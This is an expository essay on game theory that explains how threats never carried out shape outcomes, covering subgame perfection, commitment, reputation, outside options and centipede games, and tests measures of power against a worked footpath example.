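# Power in threats that are never carried out: game theory and formal AI measures of power

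## How can a threat that is never carried out decide what happens?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others will do. Economists apply it to firms competing for a market, and political scientists apply it to states in a crisis or legislators bargaining over a bill. In many of its models, one party gets its way because of what it would do if another party crossed it. Nobody crosses it, so the response never happens, and a record of every move would contain nothing to explain the result.

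This makes power hard to measure. Political scientists have looked for measures since at least the 1950s, and artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have more recently proposed formulas for how much power an artificial agent has. A formula based only on what happens, or only on a party's own options, may miss the part of that party's power that comes from a response it never makes. A game with two players and at most three possible endings is small enough to check this by hand.

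### Plans and paths

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a market with a single firm, the incumbent, and a competitor deciding whether to enter. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 5. If it enters, the incumbent can cooperate, and then each gets 2, or start a price war, and then each gets 0. These numbers, called payoffs, represent each firm's preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers.

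A game tree shows a game as a branching diagram. Play starts at a single point, each branch is an action open to the player whose turn it is, and the payoffs are listed at the tips. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, lists four things a modeller must specify: the players, the complete sequences of actions that could occur, whose turn it is at each stage, and the players' preferences over the endings. The first three make up the game form, which describes what the players can do and where it leads, but not what they want. "Perfect information" means that every player knows all the earlier moves when their turn comes.

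In game theory, a player's strategy specifies an action for every point at which the player would have to move, including points that play never reaches. This is more than a strategy in the everyday sense of a plan of what one means to do. The incumbent's strategy, for example, includes a response to entry even if the competitor stays out. If a player has several turns, its strategy covers even those that its own earlier choices rule out. Osborne grants that "strategy" is an odd word for this, and suggests reading the actions for those turns as provision for mistakes, such as what a player will do next if it intends to stop but carries on by mistake. Osborne and Rubinstein prefer to read them as the other players' beliefs about what the player would do. The other players need such beliefs because they can't choose sensibly between actions without a view of where each one leads.

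The players' strategies together produce a single sequence of actions, called the equilibrium path when the strategies form an equilibrium. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, distinguishes this path from the equilibrium, which also includes off-path responses, meaning what players would do after any departure from the path. A response is an off-path threat if it would hurt another player and that player acts differently in anticipation. Rasmusen points out that such threats influence play even if no one ever carries them out.

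The best-known notion of equilibrium comes from the mathematician John Nash. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. Write *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff, *s*ᵢ for its strategy and *s*₋ᵢ for everyone else's. The condition is then

*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ)

for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *r*ᵢ. The comparison takes place once, at the start of the game. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter notion, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which repeats the comparison further down the tree. A subgame is a part of the game that starts at one point and includes everything that can follow; with perfect information, one begins at every turn. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium the strategies are best replies to each other from each of those points onward, whether or not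 play gets there.

Backward induction is a simple way to find such an equilibrium in finite games with perfect information. We first work out what the player at each of the last turns in the tree would choose. Then we step back one turn, treat those choices as settled, and work out what the previous player would choose, and so on to the start. In the entry game, the incumbent would cooperate after entry because 2 is better than 0, so the competitor enters because 2 is better than 1. The textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* proves that this procedure finds an equilibrium in every such game. Ties can still leave the outcome unclear. In Osborne's variant of the entry game, the incumbent is indifferent between fighting and giving way, so the competitor cannot use backward induction to predict the response.

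### One game in three versions

Suppose a town council wants a landowner to keep a footpath open. The landowner can comply or put up a fence. If the fence goes up, the council can let it stand (yield) or go to court (punish). The landowner is the mover, and the council is the responder.

If the mover complies, the game ends with payoffs of (1, 3), where the first number is the mover's payoff and the second is the responder's. If the mover defies and the responder yields, the payoffs are (2, 0). If the responder punishes defiance, the mover gets 0 and the responder's payoff depends on the version of the game. In the credible version, the council thinks the path is worth a lawsuit, so it gets 1 from punishing. In the empty version, a lawsuit would cost more than the path is worth, so the council gets −1 from punishing. In the no-response version, the council has no right to sue, so defiance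 ends the game at (2, 0).

| Version | Comply | Defy, responder yields | Defy, responder punishes | Response to defiance | Mover's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | punish | comply |
| Empty | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | yield | defy |
| No-response | (1, 3) | (2, 0), with no choice to make | no such move | none | defy |

The last two columns come from backward induction. In the credible version, a responder facing defiance would get 1 from punishing and 0 from yielding, so it would punish. The mover expects this and complies, because complying gives it 1 and defying would give it 0. In the empty version, the responder would get −1 from punishing and 0 from yielding, so it would yield. The mover therefore defies and gets 2. In the no-response version, the mover has no response to predict, and it defies because that gives it 2 rather than 1.

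The mover complies only in the credible version. The equilibrium path there is the mover's single move, so the responder never acts. It still gets a payoff of 3, the most it can get in any version. The responder does get a turn in the empty version, where it yields.

The mover's choice depends on how likely it thinks punishment is. If it thinks punishment has probability *q*, defiance is worth 2(1 − *q*) to it on average and compliance is worth 1, so it complies whenever *q* is above one half. A threat is credible if its holder would want to carry it out when the moment came, and empty otherwise. A mover that knows the responder's payoffs and trusts it to act on them will therefore set *q* at 1 in the credible version and at 0 in the empty one. Punishment would reduce the mover's payoff from 2 to 0 in both versions, so the size of the damage does not determine whether the threat is credible.

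Rasmusen shows this with a lawsuit that has little chance of success. A plaintiff can pay to file the suit and then offer to settle. If the defendant refuses, the plaintiff either gives up or goes to trial. The expected award is smaller than the plaintiff's own cost of the trial, so the plaintiff would give up. The defendant foresees this and would refuse any settlement, so the plaintiff never files. The result would be the same even if the defendant's legal costs were many times the plaintiff's. The equilibrium includes an action for each of four turns, but play reaches only the first. The plaintiff never reaches the last turn, but the fact that they would give up there works against them because it lets the defendant safely refuse to settle.

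### Compliance with an empty threat

Backward induction gives one answer for the empty version, but that version has another Nash equilibrium, in which the mover complies. Suppose the responder's strategy is to punish defiance and the mover's is to comply. If the mover switched to defiance, it would get 0 instead of 1. Punishing would leave the responder 1 worse off, but because the mover complies, the responder never has to respond and gets 3 whether its strategy is to punish or to yield. Neither player can do better by switching alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

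Subgame perfection rules this pair out because, once the mover has defied, the responder does better by yielding, which brings 0, than by punishing, which brings −1. Without a credible threat of punishment, the mover has no reason to comply, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which the mover defies and the responder yields. In the credible version, compliance with the threat of punishment passes the test both at the start of the game and after defiance. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the economics prize that Nash, Selten and John Harsanyi shared in 1994, Karl-Göran Mäler said that excluding empty threats and promises let Selten make stronger predictions than Nash equilibrium allows.

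A bargaining game in Osborne and Rubinstein shows how much stronger subgame perfection is than Nash equilibrium. One player proposes how to divide two indivisible units of a good, and the other accepts or rejects. If the other player rejects, both get nothing. Each of the three possible divisions is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the proposer gives both units away because the other player's strategy is to reject anything less. That threat is empty, since a player offered one unit would rather have it than nothing. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium and leaves two possible divisions, one in which the proposer keeps both units and one in which each player gets one. The even split survives only because a player offered nothing is indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

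The same weakness means that Nash equilibrium can fail to distinguish a tough opponent from a weak one. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes a crisis in which a challenger may escalate, a defender may then resist or capitulate, and a challenger who meets resistance may attack or back down. Backing down gives either type of challenger −10, while attacking gives a tough challenger −1 and a weak one −12. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, the games with each type have the same Nash equilibria, although only the tough challenger would attack if the defender resisted. Backward induction predicts a different outcome for each game. The defender would resist a weak challenger, who therefore does not escalate. A tough challenger does escalate, and the defender capitulates because resisting would lead to an attack, so the challenger wins without attacking.

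Another way to test the empty equilibrium is to allow for accidents, as Rasmusen does with the entry game. Suppose the mover means to comply but defies by mistake with some small probability *ε*. In the empty version, a responder who plans to punish now expects *ε* less than one who plans to yield. The responder therefore prefers to yield, however small *ε* is, and the equilibrium no longer holds. In the credible version, the same mistake makes planning to punish better by *ε*, so the mover still complies.

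A responder with the payoffs of the empty version may still be able to secure compliance. Osborne and Rubinstein allow that the Nash equilibrium with the threat makes sense if the incumbent can commit to fighting in advance and cannot reconsider. But then the tree is wrong, because it gives the incumbent a free choice after entry. Rasmusen recommends drawing the commitment as a separate, earlier move, so that the modeller has to say who can commit to what. The order of moves matters here, and a table of strategies and payoffs leaves it out. Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* treats such a table as an inadequate picture of the game because one cannot tell from it whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect.

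### Power over another player

The responder seems to have power over the mover in the credible version but not in the other two. The usual source for this sense of "power" is *The Concept of Power* (1957) by the political scientist Robert Dahl. On Dahl's definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who turns traffic off its usual course therefore has power over the drivers, while a bystander who "commands" them to keep to the right, where they would drive anyway, has none.

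Dahl measures A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts in a certain way, minus the probability that B does it if A does not. In his example, a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher threatens to fail the student for not reading it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so the teacher's power in this matter is 0.98. When the threat works, the teacher doesn't fail the student, so this early measure of power already covered punishments that are never carried out.

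The formula needs an adjustment to fit the worked game. Dahl holds that A's attempt at power must come before B's response, and the teacher does act first, by announcing the threat. He separates the base of power, here the right to fail the student, from the means of using it, here the threat, and calls the base inert until someone exploits it. The responder in the worked game announces nothing. It could only move after the mover, and in the credible version it never does, so one has to compare two situations instead of two acts. The mover complies with probability 1 in the credible version and 0 in the no-response version, a difference of 1. Between the empty and no-response versions the difference is 0. On this reading, power over another party is the capacity to get it to act differently from how it otherwise would, and a party can have that capacity without acting.

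The mover complies voluntarily, in the sense that complying is its best available option, but the responder has still made it worse off. The political scientist Terry Moe makes a similar argument in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) about a robber who demands your money or your life. An economist could call handing over the wallet a voluntary exchange, since the victim prefers losing it to dying. Moe replies that the victim could have kept both wallet and life before the robber arrived, and that the robber removed that option. Similarly, the mover in the credible version chooses between endings worth 1 and 0 and takes the 1, but it would have had 2 if it had faced no response.

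Political scientists described this idea in words before they modeled it with game trees. In *Modern Government in the Making*, written while Mussolini still ruled Italy, Carl Friedrich observed that most influence changes people's conduct "without any outward appearance of change". He explained that people adjust beforehand to how they expect those with influence to react. He called this the rule of anticipated reactions, and his later book *Man and His Government* has a chapter on it.

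Friedrich's example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official of the British Foreign Office. Asked in private how far public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the office to change course. Friedrich thought that counting such reversals was the wrong way to measure the public's influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to possible moves, and they seldom had to reverse one because they usually guessed right. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Grey, hesitated to declare that Britain would fight alongside France and Russia because he believed the Liberal public's reaction would force the cabinet to resign. Grey did not make the declaration, so the cabinet did not have to resign over it. Friedrich considered the public's influence in this case "of the most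 fatal sort".

In its final wording, Friedrich's rule says that when a decision is occasionally reversed, the person or group behind the reversal probably has influence throughout that setting. Such a reversal follows a miscalculation and shows what everyone is otherwise careful to avoid. The same mechanism operates in the credible version of the worked game, but the mover knows what would follow and never miscalculates, so an observer would never see the reversals that Friedrich's rule relies on as evidence.

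The list of available moves does not determine what happens either. The credible and empty versions have the same game form: the same players, the same moves in the same order, and the same three endings. They differ only in the responder's payoff from punishing, which is 1 in the credible version and −1 in the empty one, and this difference determines whether the mover complies. Any measure computed from the game form alone must therefore give the two versions the same score. The empty and no-response versions have different game forms, since the responder has a move only in the empty version, but in both the mover defies and the payoffs are (2, 0).

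These two pairs provide two tests for any measure of power. The first is whether the measure reflects that the response exists, which separates the no-response version from the other two. The second is whether it reflects that the responder would actually make the response, which separates the credible version from the empty one.

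## When does an unplayed response give its holder power?

An unplayed response gives its holder power over another player if that player expects it and would rather comply than suffer it. Selten's subgame perfection addresses the expectation by checking whether the holder would want to carry out the response when the time came. The economist Thomas Schelling had already described threats that fail this check, but as Kamiński (2017) notes, the idea was intuitive and hard to formalize, and Selten's 1965 definition formalized it.

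The response also has to hurt enough. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, a survey of models of how states deter each other, Zagare calls a threat "capable" if carrying it out would leave the threatened player worse off than leaving things alone. In the credible version of the footpath game, a landowner whom the council sues gets 0 and one who complies gets 1, so the threat is capable. If the court could impose only a small fine that left the landowner with 1.5, the landowner would put up the fence and pay, even if the lawsuit were certain. The threatened player must also be safe after complying. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a coercer needs a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat. The footpath game meets this condition because it ends when the landowner complies. If the council could and would sue a landowner who had kept the path open, the landowner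 would have no reason to comply.

Zagare argues that deterrence can succeed without a credible threat. In his example, a challenger may make a demand, the defender may then concede or resist, and a challenger who meets resistance may fight or back down. Fighting is the worst outcome for both, so the challenger would back down. The defender would therefore resist, and the challenger, foreseeing a humiliating retreat, demands nothing. Zagare says the defender's threat lacks credibility because the defender would rather concede than fight. But the prospect of resistance is what deters the challenger, and the defender would want to resist at its turn. The threat to resist is therefore credible by Selten's test, and the disagreement is about whether to call resisting or fighting the threat.

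### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Selten published a game in which he expected real people to ignore the answer his own test gives. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a different local competitor decides whether to enter, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs in each town can be those of the entry game, where the store gets 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if the two share the market and 0 if there is a price war. Fighting the first few entrants to frighten off the rest seems sensible. Three price wars followed by 17 towns with no entry would earn the store 85, while sharing the market in all 20 would earn it 40.

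Backward induction rules this plan out. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* begins with the last town, town 20. The store has no later competitors to deter there, so it would share the market whatever it had done before, and the competitor enters. A price war in town 19 could be profitable only if it kept that last competitor out, which it can't, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every competitor enters, and the store never fights. In another Nash equilibrium, the store would fight any entrant and nobody enters, but that equilibrium fails the test because the store would not want to fight in town 20.

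Adding towns makes no difference, since the argument requires only that everyone can foresee the last town and is certain of the store's preferences. Trockel (1986) calls the credibility of threats the crucial point in the debate over whether a monopolist can deter entrants, and cites Selten's game as a model for studying it. Selten thought deterrence plausible, but the formal analysis of his game did not support that view. According to Kamiński, this game, similar games and experimental evidence made backward induction much less appealing in some games.

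One response was to keep working backward without assuming that players are certain about later choices. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that each player treat the game as a one-person decision problem and assign a probability to every later choice. A competitor has the same payoffs as the landowner in the footpath game, so it stays out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. The store has a reason to fight early price wars if it thinks they will make later competitors expect another. The proposal makes the common-sense plan rational, but only for players who already assign suitable probabilities.

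### Binding oneself

A player whose threat fails Selten's test can sometimes change the game so that the threat passes. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He distinguishes threats to do what one would do anyway, which only inform the other side of one's incentives, from threats to do something one would have no reason to do either before or after the event. To make the second kind work, the threatener has to give up the freedom not to carry it out.

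His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. Declaring $16,000 to be the limit achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. The buyer would walk away, so a seller who sees the bet accepts $16,000.

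The same device works in the empty version of the footpath game. Suppose the council can, before the landowner decides, deposit a bond of 2 with a third party, and forfeits it if it allows a fence to stand. Without the bond, the council would yield, so the landowner defies and the payoffs are (2, 0), as before. With the bond, yielding to a fence would bring the council −2 and suing would bring −1, so it would sue. The landowner now gets 0 from defiance and 1 from compliance, and complies. The council therefore deposits the bond, because it gets 3 with the bond and 0 without it. It loses nothing, because no fence goes up.

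Any bond above 1 would have the same effect, and the council would pay a fee of up to 3 to arrange one. The equilibrium path now has two moves, the deposit and the landowner's compliance, and still does not include the lawsuit. The bond lowers the council's payoff in one possible outcome and raises it in none, yet the council's equilibrium payoff rises from 0 to 3. A measure of power based only on the council's best possible payoff after defiance would fall when the bond is added.

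Schelling lists several ways a commitment can fail. The other side may not learn of it in time. It may be too easy to undo, since the house seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet, and a landowner facing a lawsuit might do the same with the bond. The threatened party may act before the commitment is made. If the fence is already standing, the council gains nothing by promising to oppose it. Or both sides may commit to incompatible positions, each unaware that the other has done so, and then both are stuck.

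Money already spent can also serve as a commitment. In the nuisance suit, the plaintiff would drop the case before trial, so the defendant refuses to settle. Rasmusen then lets the plaintiff pay the lawyer in advance, with no refund. Suppose filing costs 1, a trial costs the plaintiff 4 and the defendant 6, and the expected award is 2. A plaintiff who hasn't yet paid the lawyer would lose 2 by going to trial. Once the 4 is paid, the plaintiff gains 2 by going to trial and nothing by dropping the case, so the plaintiff would go to trial. The defendant would lose 8 there, and so will pay up to 8 to settle. If the plaintiff can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the plaintiff asks for 8, the defendant accepts, and the plaintiff keeps 3 after filing and legal costs, without a trial.

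Defendants can do the same. Rasmusen suggests this may be one reason large corporations employ lawyers on salary, whose cost does not depend on how many cases they fight. If this deters everyone from suing, the company still pays the lawyers.

### Reputation

An insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private motorist can. Schelling attributes this to the company's need to protect its reputation for later accidents. The chain-store argument seems to rule out that explanation when everyone knows the company's payoffs and there is a last accident. In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about the payoffs is enough to make reputation matter again.

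Suppose the council faces 20 landowners one after another. It has the payoffs of the empty version, so suing lowers its payoff by 1 each time. But at the start, each landowner believes there is a 1% chance that the council is "tough", meaning that it has the payoffs of the credible version and would sue every time. Each landowner sees what happened to the earlier ones.

The last landowner complies only if the chance of a tough council has risen above one half, since any other council would yield. For the landowner before that, let *p* be the current chance of a tough council. If a council that is not tough yields, it reveals its type and gets 0 from both landowners. If it sues, it loses 1 but may gain 3 from the last landowner. When *p* is below one half, it cannot sue every time in equilibrium, because the last landowner would then learn nothing from a lawsuit and would not comply. Instead,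 it sues just often enough that a lawsuit raises the last landowner's estimate to exactly one half. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of a lawsuit must then be 2*p*. (The last landowner, now indifferent, complies with probability one third, which makes the council indifferent as well, since −1 + 3 × ⅓ = 0.) The next-to-last landowner therefore complies if 2*p* is above one half, which means *p* is above one quarter.

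Each additional landowner halves the threshold, so with *n* landowners left it is 1/2ⁿ. This is below 1% for *n* = 7 (1/128) and above 1% for *n* = 6 (1/64), so the first 14 of the 20 landowners comply and the fifteenth puts up a fence. By then the council has collected 42 from a threat that it never carried out and would never want to carry out in a game with one landowner.

The doubt can be tiny, but there has to be some. *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (2024) argues that if no regime actually enjoys punishing dissidents, crackdowns cannot be fully explained as costly signals of a regime's preferences that deter later revolts by showing how harshly it would treat a failed one. In the council's case, replacing the 1% with zero brings back the chain-store result, and all 20 landowners defy.

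Deterrence also returns when no landowner is known to be the last, even if everyone knows the council's payoffs. Suppose that after each landowner, another comes with probability *δ*, and that each complies unless the council has ever let a fence stand, in which case they defy. If the council faces a fence, yielding gives it 0 now and 0 from then on, while suing gives it −1 now and preserves future compliance worth an expected 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Suing is therefore better whenever *δ* is above one quarter. The same payoffs also allow another subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every landowner defies and the council always yields. Which of the two occurs depends on what people expect of the council.

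*Social Power and Non-cooperative Game Theory* (2022) builds a general account of power on such expectations. It extends the view that social power consists in resources to games in which nobody can enforce agreements. Its central idea is a tipping point in an agent's reputation for paying or punishing the people under its power. These tipping points make threats and offers credible without an enforcer, and they stabilize the distribution of resources in society. In the footpath game with a single landowner, the tipping point is reached when the landowner puts the probability that the council will sue at one half. If that estimate rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the council's payoff rises from 0 to 3, although its legal rights and budget stay the same. Such power can also vanish quickly, as in the game without a last landowner, where the council loses all future compliance if it yields once.

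### The option to leave

In bargaining, the usual threat is to walk away. The same test determines whether this threat affects the deal, and here the size of the effect can be calculated exactly. In the lecture slides *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) analyzes two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum, say $100. A player who rejects a proposal makes the next one, with no limit on the number of rounds. A dollar received in the next round is worth only *δ* dollars now.

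This game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the proposer offers the other player exactly what rejecting the offer would be worth. If the proposer's share of the total is *x*, the other player could reject and become the proposer a round later, which is worth *δx*, so 1 − *x* = *δx* and *x* = 1/(1 + *δ*). With *δ* = 0.9, player 1 keeps $52.63 and player 2 accepts $47.37 at once.

Now suppose player 2 can respond to an offer by leaving for a sum available elsewhere. If that sum is $30, a threat to leave changes nothing, because player 1 knows that player 2 would do better by staying and making a counteroffer. If the sum is $60, player 2 would leave rather than take less, so player 1 offers $60 and keeps $40. Player 2 accepts, so nobody leaves in either case. Economists call this the outside-option principle: an exit affects the split only if it is worth more than the share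 its holder would get anyway, in which case it sets that share.

The result is different if chance, rather than a player, may end the talks. No player then has to want a breakdown for it to happen, so credibility is not an issue, and even a poor fallback increases a player's share. The table gives player 2's share of the $100 when delay costs very little or, in the last column, when each round carries a very small risk of breakdown. Player 1 gets nothing if the talks end.

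| Player 2's payoff if talks end | Share if player 2 chooses whether to leave | Share if chance may end the talks |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $50 |
| $30 | $50 | $65 |
| $60 | $60 | $80 |

The middle column follows a rule called "deal-me-out". The last column follows "split-the-difference", which gives each player their fallback plus half of what remains. Economists had often applied split-the-difference even to bargainers who could choose whether to leave. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two rules against each other in *An outside option experiment*. Their predictions differ most plainly when the exit is worth something but less than the bargained share, as in the $30 row. Deal-me-out, which predicts that such an exit is irrelevant, performed well compared with split-the-difference.

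A later experiment, reported in Kahn and Murnighan's (1993) *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, was less favorable. It varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance of termination and who moved first. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to anticipate this. Still, behavior tended to differ more between situations where the theory predicted larger differences. Together, the experiments give more support to the principle's predictions about which outside options matter than to its predictions of the exact split.

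The principle also depends on details of the game. Osborne points out that if a player can leave after the opponent rejects an offer, not only when responding to one, the game has several subgame-perfect equilibria with different properties. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If one buyer values the good at $10 and the other at $4, the principle predicts a price of $5 when the players are very patient, because the option of selling to the second buyer is worth too little to matter. Subgame perfection alone allows any price from $5 to $10, so several different sets of expectations can pass Selten's test.

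### Two players who can replace each other

A player may appear to have a strong threat because a coalition would fail without that player. In *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player*, Widgrén and Napel (2002) consider a vote among A, B and C in which a proposal passes only with the support of A and at least one of the others. A might be a federal government that needs the approval of at least one of two provinces. Suppose the winning coalition has $100 to divide.

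A can offer B almost nothing, and B does best to accept because A can otherwise turn to C. B might threaten to join C in holding out for a better deal, but this threat is not subgame perfect, because either of them would rather take A's small offer when it arrives than be left out. A therefore gets practically the whole $100.

Two standard measures of voting power give a different result because they count the coalitions in which a player's vote is decisive. The Banzhaf index gives A ¾ and B and C ¼ each, because A's vote turns three of the four possible combinations of the other two players from losing into winning, while B's turns only one. The Shapley–Shubik index, which is based on the order in which players join, gives ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙. Both indices count B's ability to make the coalition of A and B lose by leaving, even though A could replace B immediately. Widgrén and Napel prefer an index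 that gives B and C zero, because A is needed in every coalition in which B is decisive and is also decisive in one without B.

The zeros hold only if B and C cannot make binding commitments. If they could sign an enforceable contract to vote as a bloc, A would need the bloc as much as the bloc needed A, and holding out would be a real threat. The zeros also depend on what the players want. Widgrén and Napel also model players who care about where a policy lies on a line, so a voter who dislikes a proposal can prefer the status quo. Suppose the status quo is at 0, A's favorite policy is at 10, and B and C favor 3 and 4. A voter accepts a proposal only if it is no further from their favorite than 0 is, so B accepts anything up to 6 and C anything up to 8. A needs only one of them and proposes 8. C's unspoken threat to reject anything higher keeps the policy two points short of A's favorite,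 even though C is as replaceable under the voting rules as before.

### People who punish at a loss

People do carry out punishments that cost them money, which seems to undermine the distinction between credible and empty threats. In ultimatum experiments, responders often reject offers of less than half and get nothing. *Gaming with Fairness* describes a bargaining experiment by Weg and Zwick that shows how this affects the player facing the threat. Pairs divided $20 by alternating offers. Each round of delay cost one player $2 and the other 10 cents, and in theory the player with the lower cost gets nearly all of the money. In half of the conditions, players could also quit, but the threat to do so was empty in terms of money, because quitting left both players with no share of the $20 and whatever delay costs they had already run up.

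The quit move helped the high-cost players even though they used it in only 4 of 108 games. Among low-cost players making the first offer for the third time, the top quarter asked for at least $18 when quitting was impossible and at least $14 when it was possible. These players ended up with at least 80% of the money in 59% of the games without a quit move and in none of the games with one.

The usual reply is that the payoffs in a game tree must represent everything the players care about, not just money. Rasmusen says a plaintiff's threat to go to trial might be credible partly because the plaintiff would find a trial satisfying, and Schelling observes that a truly vengeful person has an advantage in making threats. If the council in the empty version values punishing a defiant landowner at *w*, suing brings it *w* − 1. When *w* is above 1, the threat is credible, and the credible version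 was the correct model. The high-cost players in the experiment may likewise have preferred getting nothing to accepting an insulting share.

This reply saves the test but could make it impossible to fail, since an analyst can always choose *w* after seeing what someone did, so *w* needs some independent limit. Zwick and Mak conjecture that people want less fairness as its price rises. A council that sues in anger when a lawsuit costs 1 should be less likely to sue when it costs 5. They also conjecture that the same person may be selfish in one setting and averse to unfairness in another, and the experiments they review support this. When each round of delay took a fixed amount from each player, bargainers came close to the extreme splits that the theory predicts. When delay shrank the sum by a percentage, the first mover's average share was lowest in the condition where the theory predicted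 it would be highest. A value of *w* measured in one game may therefore be wrong for another that differs only in how delay reduces the players' payoffs.

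## What settles what a player would do at a point that is never reached?

In the credible version of the footpath game, the council never sues, so we can't learn from its actions whether it would. Its payoffs are enough to settle the question, because the game ends after its choice and it doesn't need to predict what the landowner will do. Other threats depend on later moves, including moves by the player who has just done something unexpected, so the player holding the threat has to predict someone whose last move it failed to predict.

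### A game that should end at once

Rosenthal devised a family of games, now called centipede games, that make this problem easy to see. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) gives payoffs for versions of any length. In the three-turn version, Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. On each turn, the player can stop the game or let it continue.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
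| Ann stops at her first turn | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at her second turn | 4 | 3 |
| Ann continues at her second turn | 3 | 6 |

Ann would stop at her second turn, because 4 is better than 3, so Bob would stop before then to get 4 instead of 3. Ann foresees this and stops at once, getting 2 instead of 1. Both would have got more if play had reached Ann's second turn. Bob's plan to stop is an off-path threat because it would hurt Ann and she stops early to avoid it, even though Bob would be better off without it.

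Bob's plan depends on his prediction that Ann would stop at her next turn. But he gets to move only if Ann has already continued once, which she would not do if she reasoned as above. Let *r* be the probability Bob then gives to her continuing again. He gets 4 by stopping and 3 + 3*r* on average by continuing, so he continues if *r* is above one third. If Ann's surprising move raises *r* above one third, she gains by making it, because Bob continues and she can then stop at her second turn with 4. But then her move was a sensible plan rather than a sign of irrationality, and Bob should have stopped.

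### Mistakes, knowledge and surprise

Selten's answer was that players sometimes slip. His 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, gives every player a small chance of taking each unintended action at each turn, so play occasionally reaches every point in the tree. *The Ideas of Reinhard Selten*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, explains that an equilibrium is "trembling-hand perfect" if it is the limit of equilibria of such disturbed games as the chance of a slip shrinks to zero. In the centipede game, Bob concludes that Ann slipped. Selten treats slips at different turns as independent, so *r* is only the tiny chance of a second slip, and Bob stops.

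This gives a definite response at every point, but it depends heavily on the independence of the slips. Suppose one Ann in 1,000 always continues, whatever the payoffs, and the others continue by mistake once in 10,000 games. When Bob sees Ann continue, the chance that she is the kind who always does is about 91%, so he should continue too. Both kinds of behavior could be far rarer without changing his estimate much, because what matters is how common one is relative to the other. (Once ordinary Anns realize this, they have a reason to continue on purpose, which lowers Bob's estimate again.)

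Aumann avoids the question of how Bob would interpret an unexpected move. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proved that play follows backward induction if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The proof assumes that players would choose rationally even at turns they know play will not reach. His later paper shows that the result for the centipede game requires only that players choose rationally at the turns play reaches, and that this is common knowledge at the start.

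The proof looks for the last turn that play could reach under these assumptions. Suppose it is Ann's second turn. She would stop there, and Bob, knowing this, would have done better to stop one turn earlier, so play cannot reach that turn. Suppose instead that it is Bob's turn. He would stop, leaving Ann with 1, and Ann, knowing this, would have taken 2 at the start. Ann therefore stops at her first turn. *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, by the philosophers Broome and Rabinowicz (1999), also defends the conclusion that the game ends at the first move.

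Aumann considers the usual objection unsound, but this proof makes an answer unnecessary by leaving open what Bob would do if Ann continued. A theory of unplayed threats must specify that. Binmore makes this omission his main complaint in *Rationality and Backward Induction*. Ann can judge whether stopping is wise only by comparing it with what would follow if she continued. If continuing would be irrational, Bob would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when choosing his reply. Binmore therefore argues that a useful model of a player must allow for both rational and irrational behavior.

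He prefers a different Nash equilibrium of the three-turn game, in which Ann stops at once but Bob would continue with probability one third. Ann expects ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2 from continuing, the same as from stopping, so stopping is still a best reply. An observer would see the same move in the subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though Bob would certainly stop there if Ann continued.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker points out in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) that deciding what to do requires reasoning about situations one knows will never arise. In *Belief revision in games* (1998), he argues that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and the player's policy for revising them after a surprise. Bob may start out certain that Ann is rational and still have any of several policies. He stops if he would treat her first move as a slip,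 but continues if he would conclude from it that she always continues. His payoffs don't favor either policy.

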